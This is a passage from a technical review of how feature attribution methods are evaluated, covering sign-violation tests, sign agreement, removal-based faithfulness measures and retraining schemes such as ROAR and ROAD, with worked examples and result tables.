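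In the example review, attribution A gives its largest score, 0.40, to "good", which has a removal effect of −0.36, so A fails. Attribution B gives its largest score, 0.30, to "food", which has a removal effect of +0.02, so B passes despite its poor ranking.

The test is simpler for an unsigned method because the top score is always positive. Such a method fails whenever its top feature counted against the prediction, and its violation rate is the share of inputs on which that happens. Even a method that returned the exact absolute removal effects would fail on the example review.

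### A perfect correlation with wrong signs

An evaluator might hope to do without a new test by using one of the signed correlations. But adding 0.40 to every removal effect, as before, gives scores with a perfect correlation and no negative signs. Call them attribution C:

| | good | service | horrible | garbage | food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | −0.36 | −0.05 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
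| Attribution C | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

C therefore has the wrong sign on two of the five words.

Removing words in groups does not solve the problem. Faithfulness correlation, as Bhatt and colleagues define it, uses groups of one fixed size $k$. Adding a constant $c$ to every score adds $kc$ to the total of every group:

$$\sum_{i\in S}(\phi_i+c)=\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i+kc \qquad\text{for every } S \text{ with } |S|=k$$

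With pairs of words and $c = 0.40$, the total for "good" and "service" rises from −0.41 to 0.39, and the total for "horrible" and "food" rises from 0.30 to 1.10. All ten pairs gain 0.80, so the correlation stays the same. For any fixed group size, C gets the same correlation as the removal effects themselves would. Mixing groups of different sizes would generally change C's correlation, because larger groups would gain more.

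C also passes the violation test. Its top word, "horrible", scores 0.68 and did support the verdict. The errors are in "good" and "service", which the test does not check.

Squared error does detect the problem with C. C's scores track the changes in output perfectly, but each is off by 0.40, so the mean squared error over single removals is 0.160. That is worse than A's 0.119 and more than three times the 0.050 of an attribution that scores every word zero. In their comparison of faithfulness measures, Shanklin and colleagues describe infidelity as requiring the scores to predict the changes in output, while faithfulness correlation requires only that the scores track those changes.

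This protection disappears if the evaluator rescales the scores first, as in the version of infidelity that *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* describes. The best scaling factor for C is about 0.26, which reduces its error to 0.036. The rescaled errors of A and B are 0.050 and 0.040, so C has the lowest error of the three.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values could not produce C, because they satisfy completeness, which here requires the scores to sum to a difference between two probabilities. That difference cannot exceed 1, and C's scores sum to 2.09. But scores like C's are plausible, since RISE also gives positive scores to pixels that oppose the class.

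### Nine methods on text and visual questions

Liu and colleagues ran their test on six tasks and nine datasets. Seven of the datasets contain text, and their tasks are judging sentiment, sorting articles by topic, recognising paraphrases, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering simple questions about a short text. The other two, VQA 2.0 and GQA, contain questions about photographs.

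They used eight model architectures. Each of the four text models combines a recurrent or convolutional network with one of two kinds of attention. The four models for visual questions are BUTD, a simpler attention model called StrongBaseline, and two transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT. All results are averages over their three ways of removing a feature (deletion, zero attention and a mask token).

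Five of the nine attribution methods work on any of these models. They are raw attention, attention times gradient, input times gradient, integrated gradients, and attention times norm, which multiplies each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to. The other four are for transformers only. Partial LRP applies layer-wise relevance propagation to the last attention layer, and attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers. Transformer attribution and generic attention attribution also work through all layers, but use gradients as well. The appendix gives these averages, with random scores for comparison:

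| Method | Violation rate, other models | Absolute rank correlation, other models | Violation rate, transformers | Absolute rank correlation, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.425 | −0.030 | 0.468 | 0.000 |
| Raw attention | 0.309 | 0.411 | 0.454 | 0.360 |
| Attention times norm | 0.244 | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.136 |
| Input times gradient | 0.121 | 0.437 | 0.501 | 0.321 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.095 | 0.470 | 0.419 | 0.318 |
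| Attention times gradient | 0.069 | 0.535 | 0.287 | 0.131 |
| Partial LRP | – | – | 0.461 | 0.301 |
| Attention rollout | – | – | 0.434 | 0.105 |
| Transformer attribution | – | – | 0.265 | 0.299 |
| Generic attention attribution | – | – | 0.212 | 0.434 |

On transformers, raw attention tracks importance fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.360 against 0 for random scores. But its violation rate of 0.454 is hardly better than the 0.468 of random scores. Attention times gradient has a much lower violation rate of 0.287, but a rank correlation of only 0.131. The importance and sign tests therefore rank these two methods in opposite order, which is the study's best evidence that a method can do well on one property and poorly on the other in real models.

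On the other models, attention times gradient is the best of the five methods on both measures, so there is no such conflict. If all models were like these, a separate test of the sign would rarely change which method people choose.

Every method has some violations, and the rates differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. Integrated gradients had a violation rate of 4% on BUTD and 23% on the convolutional text model with additive attention.

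### What the older measures miss

Liu and colleagues claim that existing measures can't detect these violations. They tested this with LXMERT on GQA for three methods: raw attention, attention times gradient, and integrated gradients. They averaged each input's violation results into a level between 0 and 1, drew equal numbers of inputs at each level, and compared how the inputs scored on four older measures. These were sufficiency, comprehensiveness, absolute rank correlation, and the area under the curve of the model's performance as the evaluator masks up to 90% of the top-ranked features.

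The distributions hardly changed across violation levels. For raw attention, sufficiency scores at level 0 were close to those at level 1, where the top feature's sign was consistently wrong. Liu and colleagues think this is because the older measures cover a large share of the input. They found that lower-ranked features often have the right sign even when the top feature doesn't, so a single error at the top makes little difference to the total. They therefore test the top feature by itself.

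The check covers one model and one dataset, and it concerns differences between inputs. When the aim is to compare methods, the older measures do better than the claim suggests. On the models other than transformers, comprehensiveness puts the five methods in nearly the same order as the violation rate, and only the first two change places:

| Method | Violation rate (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
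|---|---|---|
| Attention times gradient | 0.069 | 0.359 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.095 | 0.370 |
| Input times gradient | 0.121 | 0.310 |
| Attention times norm | 0.244 | 0.257 |
| Raw attention | 0.309 | 0.248 |

Comprehensiveness measures a signed change in probability, so a method scores lower when it ranks opposing words near the top. On transformers, the rankings of the nine methods by comprehensiveness and by polarity consistency match less closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.5, though the same two methods come first and second in both. So comprehensiveness may be adequate for finding a method that mostly avoids opposing features, but it won't identify the inputs on which the top feature has the wrong sign.

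### Depth, architecture and task

Liu and colleagues ran five methods on both groups of models, and all five had higher violation rates on transformers. They suspected the number of stacked layers was responsible. To test this, they added nonlinear layers to the four text models and measured violation rates on Yelp and SST, two sentiment datasets. The rates rose with the number of layers for almost every method on both datasets.

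A likely reason is that a gradient describes the model's behaviour only close to the current input, while removing a word is a large change. The more nonlinear layers between the word and the output, the weaker the relation between the gradient and the effect of removal. Similarly, an attention weight measures how much of a word's vector enters an average, but every later layer can change that vector's effect on the prediction.

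The experiment is reasonable evidence that depth matters in small recurrent and convolutional networks. It doesn't show that depth explains the results on transformers, because Liu and colleagues tested transformers only on visual question answering, while the averages for the other models come mostly from text. These tasks differ in many ways, including the number of possible answers, which is at most 20 for the text datasets but 3,130 for VQA 2.0 and 1,842 for GQA. A higher violation rate on transformers could come from the task.

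A comparison within visual question answering partly separates the effect of the task from that of the architecture. BUTD is not a transformer, but like VisualBERT and LXMERT it works on image regions found by an object detector. Raw attention had a violation rate of about 40% on both BUTD and LXMERT, so for raw attention the task may account for much of the apparent difference between architectures. Integrated gradients had a rate of 4% on BUTD but averaged 42% on the two transformers, a gap too large to attribute to the task.

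### Separating the sign from the choice of feature

Liu and colleagues attribute the high violation rate of raw attention to its lack of negative scores. They tested this with two variants of attention times gradient, one that multiplies each attention weight only by the sign of its gradient and one that multiplies it only by the gradient's absolute value. They stress that the sign alone improves greatly on raw attention, and that removing the sign from the full product increases violations.

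Both statements are true, but the results support a second conclusion that Liu and colleagues do not draw. Multiplying by the sign never changes the size of a nonzero product, so that variant has the same top feature as raw attention and differs only in the sign. Multiplying by the absolute gradient can change which feature comes first, but all the scores stay nonnegative. The four methods therefore form a two-by-two experiment:

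| Scores | Top feature chosen by | Sign | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | attention | always positive | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention times sign of gradient | attention | from gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention times absolute gradient | attention and gradient | always positive | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention times gradient | attention and gradient | from gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

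On Yelp, adding the sign to raw attention cuts the violation rate by 0.15, while changing the top feature without adding a sign cuts it by 0.16. The reductions are 0.10 and 0.21 on AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, and 0.13 and 0.15 on VQA 2.0. So a method that can't express direction does better on all three datasets than one that has the gradient's sign but keeps attention's choice of feature. Making both changes gives the lowest violation rates.

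The choice of feature probably matters so much because features with large effects tend to support the predicted class, which is why the model predicted it. Features with hardly any effect are as likely to oppose that class as to support it. If raw attention often puts its largest weight on a feature that barely matters, many of its violations result from poor importance ranking, and whether they occurred would be close to chance even if the weights had signs. The violation rate mixes ranking errors with sign errors, although Liu and colleagues designed it to isolate sign errors.

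The results on transformers support the same conclusion. The two methods with the lowest violation rates there are unsigned in their published form. Generic attention attribution, the best at 0.212, multiplies each layer's attention weights by their gradients, sets negative products to zero, and then combines the layers (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, 2021). Transformer attribution, second at 0.265, also keeps only the positive products (*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, 2020). Input times gradient, which is signed, has the highest rate, at 0.501, and does worse than random scores.

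An unsigned method can achieve a low violation rate by leaving out opposing features. For the example review, it might return scores of 0, 0, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.02, and it would pass because its top word is "horrible". A method that kept exact positive removal effects and set the rest to zero would have a violation rate of zero on any dataset. Its readers would never be misled about the top word, but in the example they wouldn't learn that "good" had the largest effect on the verdict.

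There are practical reasons to discard negative products. In *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) tried all three ways of using the gradient in image transformers. Heatmaps with absolute gradients highlighted recognisable objects but did not distinguish between classes. In a photograph of two animals, full gradients gave positive scores to the animal being explained and negative scores to the other, as a signed attribution should. But when a photograph contained a single object, full gradients often failed to cover it. Cui and colleagues suggest that without a clear competitor, the negative scores reflect a mixture of the 999 other classes. They based their comparison on how the heatmaps looked for example photographs, so it helps explain why developers prefer positive-only methods but is weak evidence about faithfulness.

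### Testing one feature per input

The violation test checks only one sign per input. C therefore passes with two wrong signs out of five, while an attribution with just one wrong sign can fail. The test covers a fifth of the explanation for a five-word review, but half a percent for a 200-word review.

Liu and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that an average over many features hides an error in the top one. They also compared inputs that passed and failed, again for LXMERT on GQA. When the top feature's sign was right, the other features' scores also agreed closely with their measured effects. When it was wrong, the features with the largest scores tended to have effects opposite to their scores, and attention times gradient gave some strongly supporting features its most negative scores. This suggests that the top feature is informative about the rest of the explanation. But lower-ranked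 features often had the right sign even in the failures, so a violation does not mean that the whole explanation is wrong.

The test also treats all effects alike, however small. B passes because of "food", the least important word in the review, and would fail if a different mask token reversed that word's tiny effect. A fails because of the most important word, but the violation rate gives both results equal weight. Evaluators could reduce this noise by counting a violation only when the removal effect exceeds some threshold, or by reporting the average size of the effects behind the violations. A rate of 0.45 would be alarming if the top features typically had removal effects of −0.30, but much less so if the effects were around −0.01. The violation rates that Liu and colleagues report do not distinguish between these cases.

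A method can fail the test even when it is correct by its own definition. For example, correctly calculated Shapley values can fail because they average over many removals, while the test uses just one.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring effects by removal is a limitation, but note that they averaged over three ways of removing features, which earlier work had found promising for reducing out-of-distribution inputs. They also concede that noise in the model, such as its biases, can affect which inputs count as violations, but they consider such errors unavoidable in current evaluations. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one replacement value, but it cannot correct an error that all three replacements share, and it does not address the problem of small effects.

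### Methods that make no claim about direction

The violation test assumes that an attribution's sign shows the direction of a word's effect, but a defender of attention could object that nobody claimed this of attention weights. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of a component's "overall importance to a model", which concerns only the size of the effect. If a large weight means only that a word mattered, then A's score for "good" is correct, and the test penalises it for a sign it was never meant to have. Shanklin and colleagues support this objection with the more general point that attributions do not determine how they should be interpreted. One can read the same scores as predictions of how the output will change, as a ranking by importance, or as a way of selecting a few features.

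However, readers tend to adopt that reading. Jain and Wallace show an attention heatmap for a negative film review in which the word "waste" has a large weight. They remark that it is tempting to conclude that "waste" is largely responsible for the negative verdict, which would mean that the word supports it. A developer who labels a heatmap "why the model said this" invites the same conclusion, whatever the method's inventors intended.

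People who work with attributions also say they care about the sign of a feature's contribution. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Nineteen called the sign critical information, 21 said the same of the set of top features, and 18 paid close attention to the order of those features. One said they would trust a model's prediction of a loan denial if the explanation showed a bankruptcy counting towards the denial, but not if it showed the bankruptcy counting against it.

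The interviews show that many users want a sign, but interviews can't establish which sign is faithful. The data scientist in the loan example preferred the explanation that made sense, and so was judging plausibility. A model could have learned to count a past bankruptcy in an applicant's favour, and a faithful explanation would have to report that.

Liu and colleagues partly accept the objection. They write that their results do not necessarily make attention-based explanations meaningless, but maintain that readers cannot tell from an explanation without reliable signs whether a feature contributed to the prediction. This position is fair if the violation rate of an unsigned method measures how often readers would be wrong to take the top feature as a reason for the prediction. For raw attention on transformers, they would be wrong on about 45% of inputs. This figure is not evidence against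 using attention to find which words to investigate.

### Checking more than the top sign

The simplest alternative is sign agreement, the share of all features whose score has the same sign as their removal effect:

$$\text{sign agreement}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\phi_i)=\operatorname{sign}(\Delta_i)\big]$$

The term in brackets is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A and C both get 3 out of 5, and B gets 5 out of 5. Sign agreement detects the errors in C, which the violation test misses. Unlike squared error, it also works for scores in any units, which is useful because units differ widely between methods. All but one of the data scientists interviewed said they could not directly compare values from different methods.

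Its weakness is that it gives "food" as much weight as "good". In a long text, most words barely affect the output, and the signs of their removal effects may be mostly noise, so even an excellent attribution could score only a little above one half. One remedy is to weight each word by the size of its removal effect, and another is to look only at the top features. Krishna and colleagues use the second to compare two explanations of the same prediction. They take the top $k$ features of each by absolute score, count those that appear in both sets with the same sign, and divide by $k$. *OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark for attribution methods, uses the same measure to compare an explanation with a known correct one.

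When $k$ is smaller than the number of features, both wrong signs and missing features lower this version of sign agreement. Krishna and colleagues compared LIME with KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values by sampling, on regions of photographs. Sign agreement was 92.2%, and the two methods shared 95.4% of their top features. Opposite signs therefore account for about 3 percentage points of the 7.8-point shortfall, and different features account for the rest. An evaluator interested in signs should report both numbers.

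Signed rank correlation compares the order of the signed scores with the order of the signed removal effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed use it to measure direction, alongside an absolute rank correlation for importance. The signed correlation covers every feature, but like the Pearson correlation it is unaffected by adding a constant, so C gets a perfect score. It checks whether the features are ordered from most supportive to most opposed, but not where the scores change from positive to negative.

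Krishna and colleagues also define signed rank agreement, a stricter measure with a confusingly similar name. It counts a top feature only if it has the same sign and the same position in both explanations, with positions set by absolute score. With the removal effects as the second explanation, the measures give these results for the example review:

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation test | fails | passes | passes |
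| Sign agreement, all five words | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Signed rank correlation | −0.10 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement, top three words | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Absolute rank correlation | 1 | −1 | −0.10 |
| Mean squared error over single removals | 0.119 | 0.046 | 0.160 |

B has perfect sign agreement but the worst possible absolute rank correlation, so a test of signs needs a test of importance beside it. Using both measures also catches A and C, whose wrong signs lower their sign agreement to 0.60. Signed rank agreement penalizes all three attributions in a single number, but it counts a word only if its rank matches exactly. C gives "horrible" and "garbage" the right sign and the right order relative to each other, but neither counts because "good" has dropped out of first place and moved both of them up by one.

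## The view that removing inputs is an unreliable test

Rank correlation, sign agreement and squared error all compare an attribution with removal effects, so they can be no more reliable than those effects. Critics doubt that a removal effect measures what the removed feature contributed. A sentence with a mask token or a photograph with a blank square is an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in the model's training. When the output changes, the evaluator sees only the total change, part of which may come from losing the feature and part from the model's arbitrary response to such an input.

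This affects size and sign alike. Suppose the effects given earlier for the example review are those of the words alone, but the mask token has an effect of its own and lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.06 wherever it appears. Every measured removal effect is then 0.06 too high:

| | good | service | horrible | garbage | food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of losing the word | −0.36 | −0.05 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
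| Measured removal effect | −0.30 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

"Service" now seems to support the verdict, "horrible" has replaced "good" as the most important word, and "food" looks four times as important as it is. An attribution that was right about every word would score only 0.8 on both sign agreement and absolute rank correlation, and the evaluator would blame the attribution.

### Responses that the model never learned

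Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept the objection but think its usual form is too weak. For a single trained model, the output clearly changed because the evaluator replaced some features. A model for which the masked input was in-distribution would be a different model, trained on different data.

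Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. A model has learned nothing about inputs it never saw, so its response to them depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings. They call explanations based on those responses "socially misaligned", borrowing a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

Proponents of this view imagine a classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Removing the word always leaves the same input, a lone mask token, which never occurred in training. Suppose two copies of the classifier, trained from different starting weights, both give "dull" a probability of 0.80 for "negative". If their starting weights lead one copy to give the mask token 0.30 and the other 0.90, the removal effect of "dull" is +0.50 in the first copy and −0.10 in the second. The sign differs even though both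 copies learned the same thing about "dull".

### Remove and retrain

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this problem for images. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset with the average colour. The accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. So about 63 of the 76 lost points came from the first network's unfamiliarity with such images, and about 13 from missing information.

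Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), therefore trains a new network each time. The evaluator scores every training and test image with an attribution method, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, trains a network from scratch on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the method was at finding informative pixels. Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it did not fall until the 12 uninformative features were gone.

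They then tested 18 attribution methods and two controls that ignore the model, a random order and an edge detector. These are some of the accuracies after removing 90% of the pixels, in percent, averaged over five networks:

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
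| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 75.7 | 59.8 |
| SmoothGrad-squared | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 |

The three popular methods in the middle rows did worse than a random order on every dataset. The last two, SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad, did far better. SmoothGrad-squared averages the squared gradients over 15 noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy gradients. Neither can produce a negative score. Squaring alone, without the noise, lifted the three popular methods to slightly better than random. Since squaring keeps the order of magnitudes and discards the signs, Hooker and colleagues suggested that magnitude may be far more informative about importance than direction is.

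The ROAR paper acknowledges two limits. Accuracy may not drop until every copy of a redundant feature is gone, and the retrained network is not the network that the attribution explained. The second limit is serious for a test of faithfulness because a faithful attribution gives a low score to a useful cue that the original model ignores. The retrained network can learn to use that cue, and the faithful attribution then scores badly. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on choosing baselines for attributions, accordingly treats ROAR as more a test of whether an explanation finds the dataset's key features.

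### Averaging over replacements and disguising them

The simplest reply to the objection is to average over several replacements, as Liu and colleagues do. But averaging is less useful if some replacements are much worse than others, as Hase and colleagues found for text. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, using five removal methods, and took the fall in accuracy as a sign of how unusual the altered text was for the model. Accuracy fell least with mask tokens and blocked attention. On one combination of model and dataset, zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did.

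In the fifth way, a language model filled each gap with likely words, and the evaluator averaged the classifier's predictions, weighting each by how likely the filling was. This regularly came out more than 10 points behind the best method. The result shows that natural-looking text isn't necessarily a neutral replacement, since a fluent filling can bring in sentiment of its own. It doesn't prove that the filled-in sentences were stranger.

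For images, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a problem that retraining makes worse. If removed pixels all have the same colour, a retrained network can detect where they were. A heatmap that traces the object leaves a hole in the object's shape, which the network can use to classify the image, so ROAR can penalise a heatmap for outlining the right object. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) had already warned of such extra cues. Rong and colleagues measured them by training a network only on the masks, or maps of which pixels the test would remove, for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For one attribution method, the masks alone gave almost 80% accuracy, against 85% for the full images.

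Their remedy is to make the removed pixels hard to spot. Each becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a little noise added:

$$x_{i,j}=\tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours})+\tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})+\text{noise}$$

When neighbouring pixels are both missing, their equations form a linear system that can be solved quickly. Rong and colleagues checked the result on eight attribution methods by comparing a test that removes the highest-ranked pixels first with one that removes the lowest-ranked first. With a fixed colour and retraining, the two versions ranked the methods with a correlation of −0.01. With the new replacement, the correlation rose to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also came to agree, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining. The resulting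 test, remove and debias (ROAD), takes less than 1% of ROAR's computing time.

Agreement of 0.61 still allows considerable conflict. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, applied ROAD with both removal orders to two networks trained on different datasets. None of the correlations between the four rankings reached 0.8, their threshold for strong agreement. Disagreement between removal orders on the same network is harder to excuse than disagreement between networks, which need not be a fault because an attribution method may suit one network better than another.

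ROAR and ROAD also tend to give better results for smooth heatmaps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred heatmaps without using the model, so the blurring could not add any information about it. Blurring still improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. The shape of the removed area explains much of this. On a dataset of bird photographs, removing a random 90% of the pixels left a retrained network with 62% accuracy, but removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 5.3%. This casts doubt on the largest successes in Hooker and colleagues' table, SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, so some of their advantage may come from compactness alone.

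However, blurring can be legitimate. Averaging neighbouring scores can cancel noise, and a less noisy heatmap may point to the right region more accurately even though it contains no new information. Song and colleagues establish that a better ROAR score is not enough to show that a heatmap reflects the model more closely.

An easy safeguard for any removal test is to delete the same amount of the input using a map that ignores the model. Both deletions produce strange inputs, so comparing their effects is more informative than measuring either alone. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) required heatmaps to beat such controls. On a detector that classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, no heatmap beat a random one. On a better detector, 12 of 17 did so for edited photographs. They consider beating the controls necessary for faithfulness but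 not sufficient. Given the rectangle result, the control should also remove areas similar in shape to those the heatmap removes.

### Training the model on incomplete inputs

A third reply is to adapt the model instead of the replacement. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every text to the training data, with 50% to 95% of its words removed at random and the label unchanged, so that incomplete texts were no longer out-of-distribution. With random words missing, accuracy was up to 22.9 points higher than for ordinary models, and the choice of replacement made almost no difference. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

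The change also affects which explanations score best. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, Hase and colleagues compared LIME with Anchors, a method that looks for a few words sufficient to fix the prediction. Anchors had the better sufficiency score for ordinary models (11.9 points against 20.0 for LIME, where lower is better), but LIME had the better score for models trained on incomplete texts (27.1 against 31.0 for Anchors).

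This reply is the most convincing of the three for anyone about to train a model, because the evaluator explains and tests the same model. It does not help with a model already in use, because retraining would produce a different model and the results would apply to that one.

### Negative scores left behind in the image

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, agree that the model must adapt to incomplete inputs, but argue that ROAR adapts it to the wrong ones. ROAR removes pixels from the highest signed score downwards, so after it has removed 90%, only the lowest-scoring pixels remain. For a signed method, these include strongly negative pixels, which oppose the predicted class. Such pixels can be highly informative about the image, and the retrained network learns to use them.

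Removing inputs can turn evidence against a class into evidence for it. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images of each of the ten digits, and a certain vertical stroke appears in 900 of the 1s and 600 of the 7s. The stroke suggests a 1, so it gets high scores in the 1s and negative scores in the 7s. Before removal, 600 of the 1,500 images with the stroke, or 40%, are 7s. ROAR then deletes the stroke from the 1s, where its score is high, and leaves it in the 7s. Every remaining image with the stroke is a 7, so the retrained network can use the stroke to recognise 7s. The mutual information between the stroke and whether an image is a 7, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, rises from 0.09 to 0.23 bits. Cai and colleagues show real examples in which the pixels left from a 7 look like a 1, and those left from a 9 look like a 4.

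They call what remains residual information, and offer a proof that such shared features become more useful. The proof assumes that removal deletes the feature from every image of the other class, and it relies on an approximation. It shows how information leaks, but measuring the size of the leak requires experiments.

Cai and colleagues propose three changes:

- Rank pixels by absolute score before removing them, so that strongly negative pixels go too. Redundant pixels can still carry information.
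- Keep the highest-scoring pixels, remove the rest, and retrain. High accuracy now counts in the method's favour. The test no longer requires a method to find everything informative in the data, only to find pixels that are useful.
- Fine-tune the explained model instead of training a new one. In the cheapest version, only the classification head, the last layer, changes. The layers that extract features from the image stay as they were, so the test remains closer to the model under explanation. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training passes, it runs about 100 times faster than retraining.

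They tested the second change on three small datasets, each with its own network: handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10, and larger photographs in ten classes (STL10). These are the accuracies with 10% of the pixels left, in percent:

| Dataset | Pixels left | Random order | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | lowest scores (ROAR, low is good) | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
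| MNIST | highest scores (high is good) | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | lowest scores (ROAR, low is good) | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | highest scores (high is good) | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| STL10 | lowest scores (ROAR, low is good) | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| STL10 | highest scores (high is good) | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |

Under ROAR, all three methods do worse than random, as Hooker and colleagues had found, and integrated gradients is the worst of the three on MNIST but the best on STL10. When the test keeps the highest-scoring inputs, all three beat random and integrated gradients ranks first on every dataset, although its lead of 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 is smaller than the variation between training runs. Fine-tuning gives the same order, with a clearer gap on CIFAR-10.

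Comparing the two rows for each dataset helps show whether a method gets the signs right. If it does, Cai and colleagues suggest, its highest-scoring pixels should be more useful than its lowest-scoring ones. Integrated gradients meets this condition on all three datasets. Gradients and SmoothGrad fail it on CIFAR-10 and STL10, where the lowest-scoring pixels are slightly more useful. Their success in the second row for CIFAR-10 therefore comes from finding relevant pixels, not from giving them the right sign. A raw gradient can get the sign wrong because it measures the effect of making a pixel brighter, which may differ in sign from the effect of the pixel's presence.

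The mask can still reveal the class when the test keeps pixels and retrains the network. The leak that Rong and colleagues found lowers a method's score under ROAR, but raises it here because high accuracy counts as good. Some of the improvement may come from networks using the outline of the kept pixels. Fine-tuning only the last layer should reduce this, because the network cannot learn new ways of detecting outlines. Cai and colleagues object to disguised replacements because scores such as integrated gradients are relative to a baseline, so a test that fills in other values no longer matches what the scores mean.

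Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the top pixels instead of removing them, but dismissed that test because it barely separated the methods. Cai and colleagues reply that ROAR only seemed to separate them better because the comparison mixed signed methods, which leave residual information behind, with squared ones, which don't.

### Integrated gradients on a transformer

For ImageNet, Cai and colleagues used ResNet-50 and the Swin transformer, and fine-tuned only the classification head. They ran two tests, one that removes the pixels with the lowest signed scores and one that removes those with the largest absolute scores. They also added more methods, including expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines, and smoothed integrated gradients, which adds noise to the points along the path. With 40% of the pixels removed, the accuracies in percent were:

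| Method | ResNet-50, lowest signed scores removed (high is good) | ResNet-50, largest absolute scores removed (low is good) | Swin, lowest signed scores removed | Swin, largest absolute scores removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 43.3 | 43.3 | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| Gradient | 36.4 | 32.7 | 49.7 | 54.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.0 | 22.6 | 43.8 | 29.8 |
| Input times gradient | 46.2 | 29.2 | 55.9 | 53.5 |
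| Integrated gradients | 51.9 | 25.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |
| Expected gradients | 51.1 | 25.2 | 67.8 | 50.4 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 57.6 | 22.3 | 69.3 | 38.5 |

On ResNet-50, integrated gradients does well on both tests. On the Swin transformer, it is only a little better than random on the first test and slightly worse than random on the second.

Cai and colleagues suggest two causes. The transformer's output may be flat along much of the path from the baseline to the image, so that most of the averaged gradients are uninformative. Integrated gradients would then have little advantage over input times gradient, which uses a single point, and the two do perform alike. The other possible cause is cancellation, as with $f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1-x_2)^2$ at the point $(1,1)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$. The two inputs stay equal along the whole path, so the output and both gradients stay at zero,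 and both features get a score of zero. Yet removing either one alone changes the output from 0 to 1.

Adding noise moves the path off this line, which could explain why the smoothed version recovers. Expected gradients uses many paths, and its better results fit the same explanation. But Cai and colleagues did not test the two causes separately, and smoothing might also help for the reason Song and colleagues give.

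On the transformer, SmoothGrad has the best score when the test ranks pixels by the absolute size of their scores and the worst when it ranks them by signed score. The pixels with large absolute scores are the ones that matter, but ranking by signed score makes the test discard many of them. A retraining test therefore requires the same choice between absolute size and signed score as the simpler measures, and which method scores best depends on that choice.

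### Choosing the test that agrees with theory

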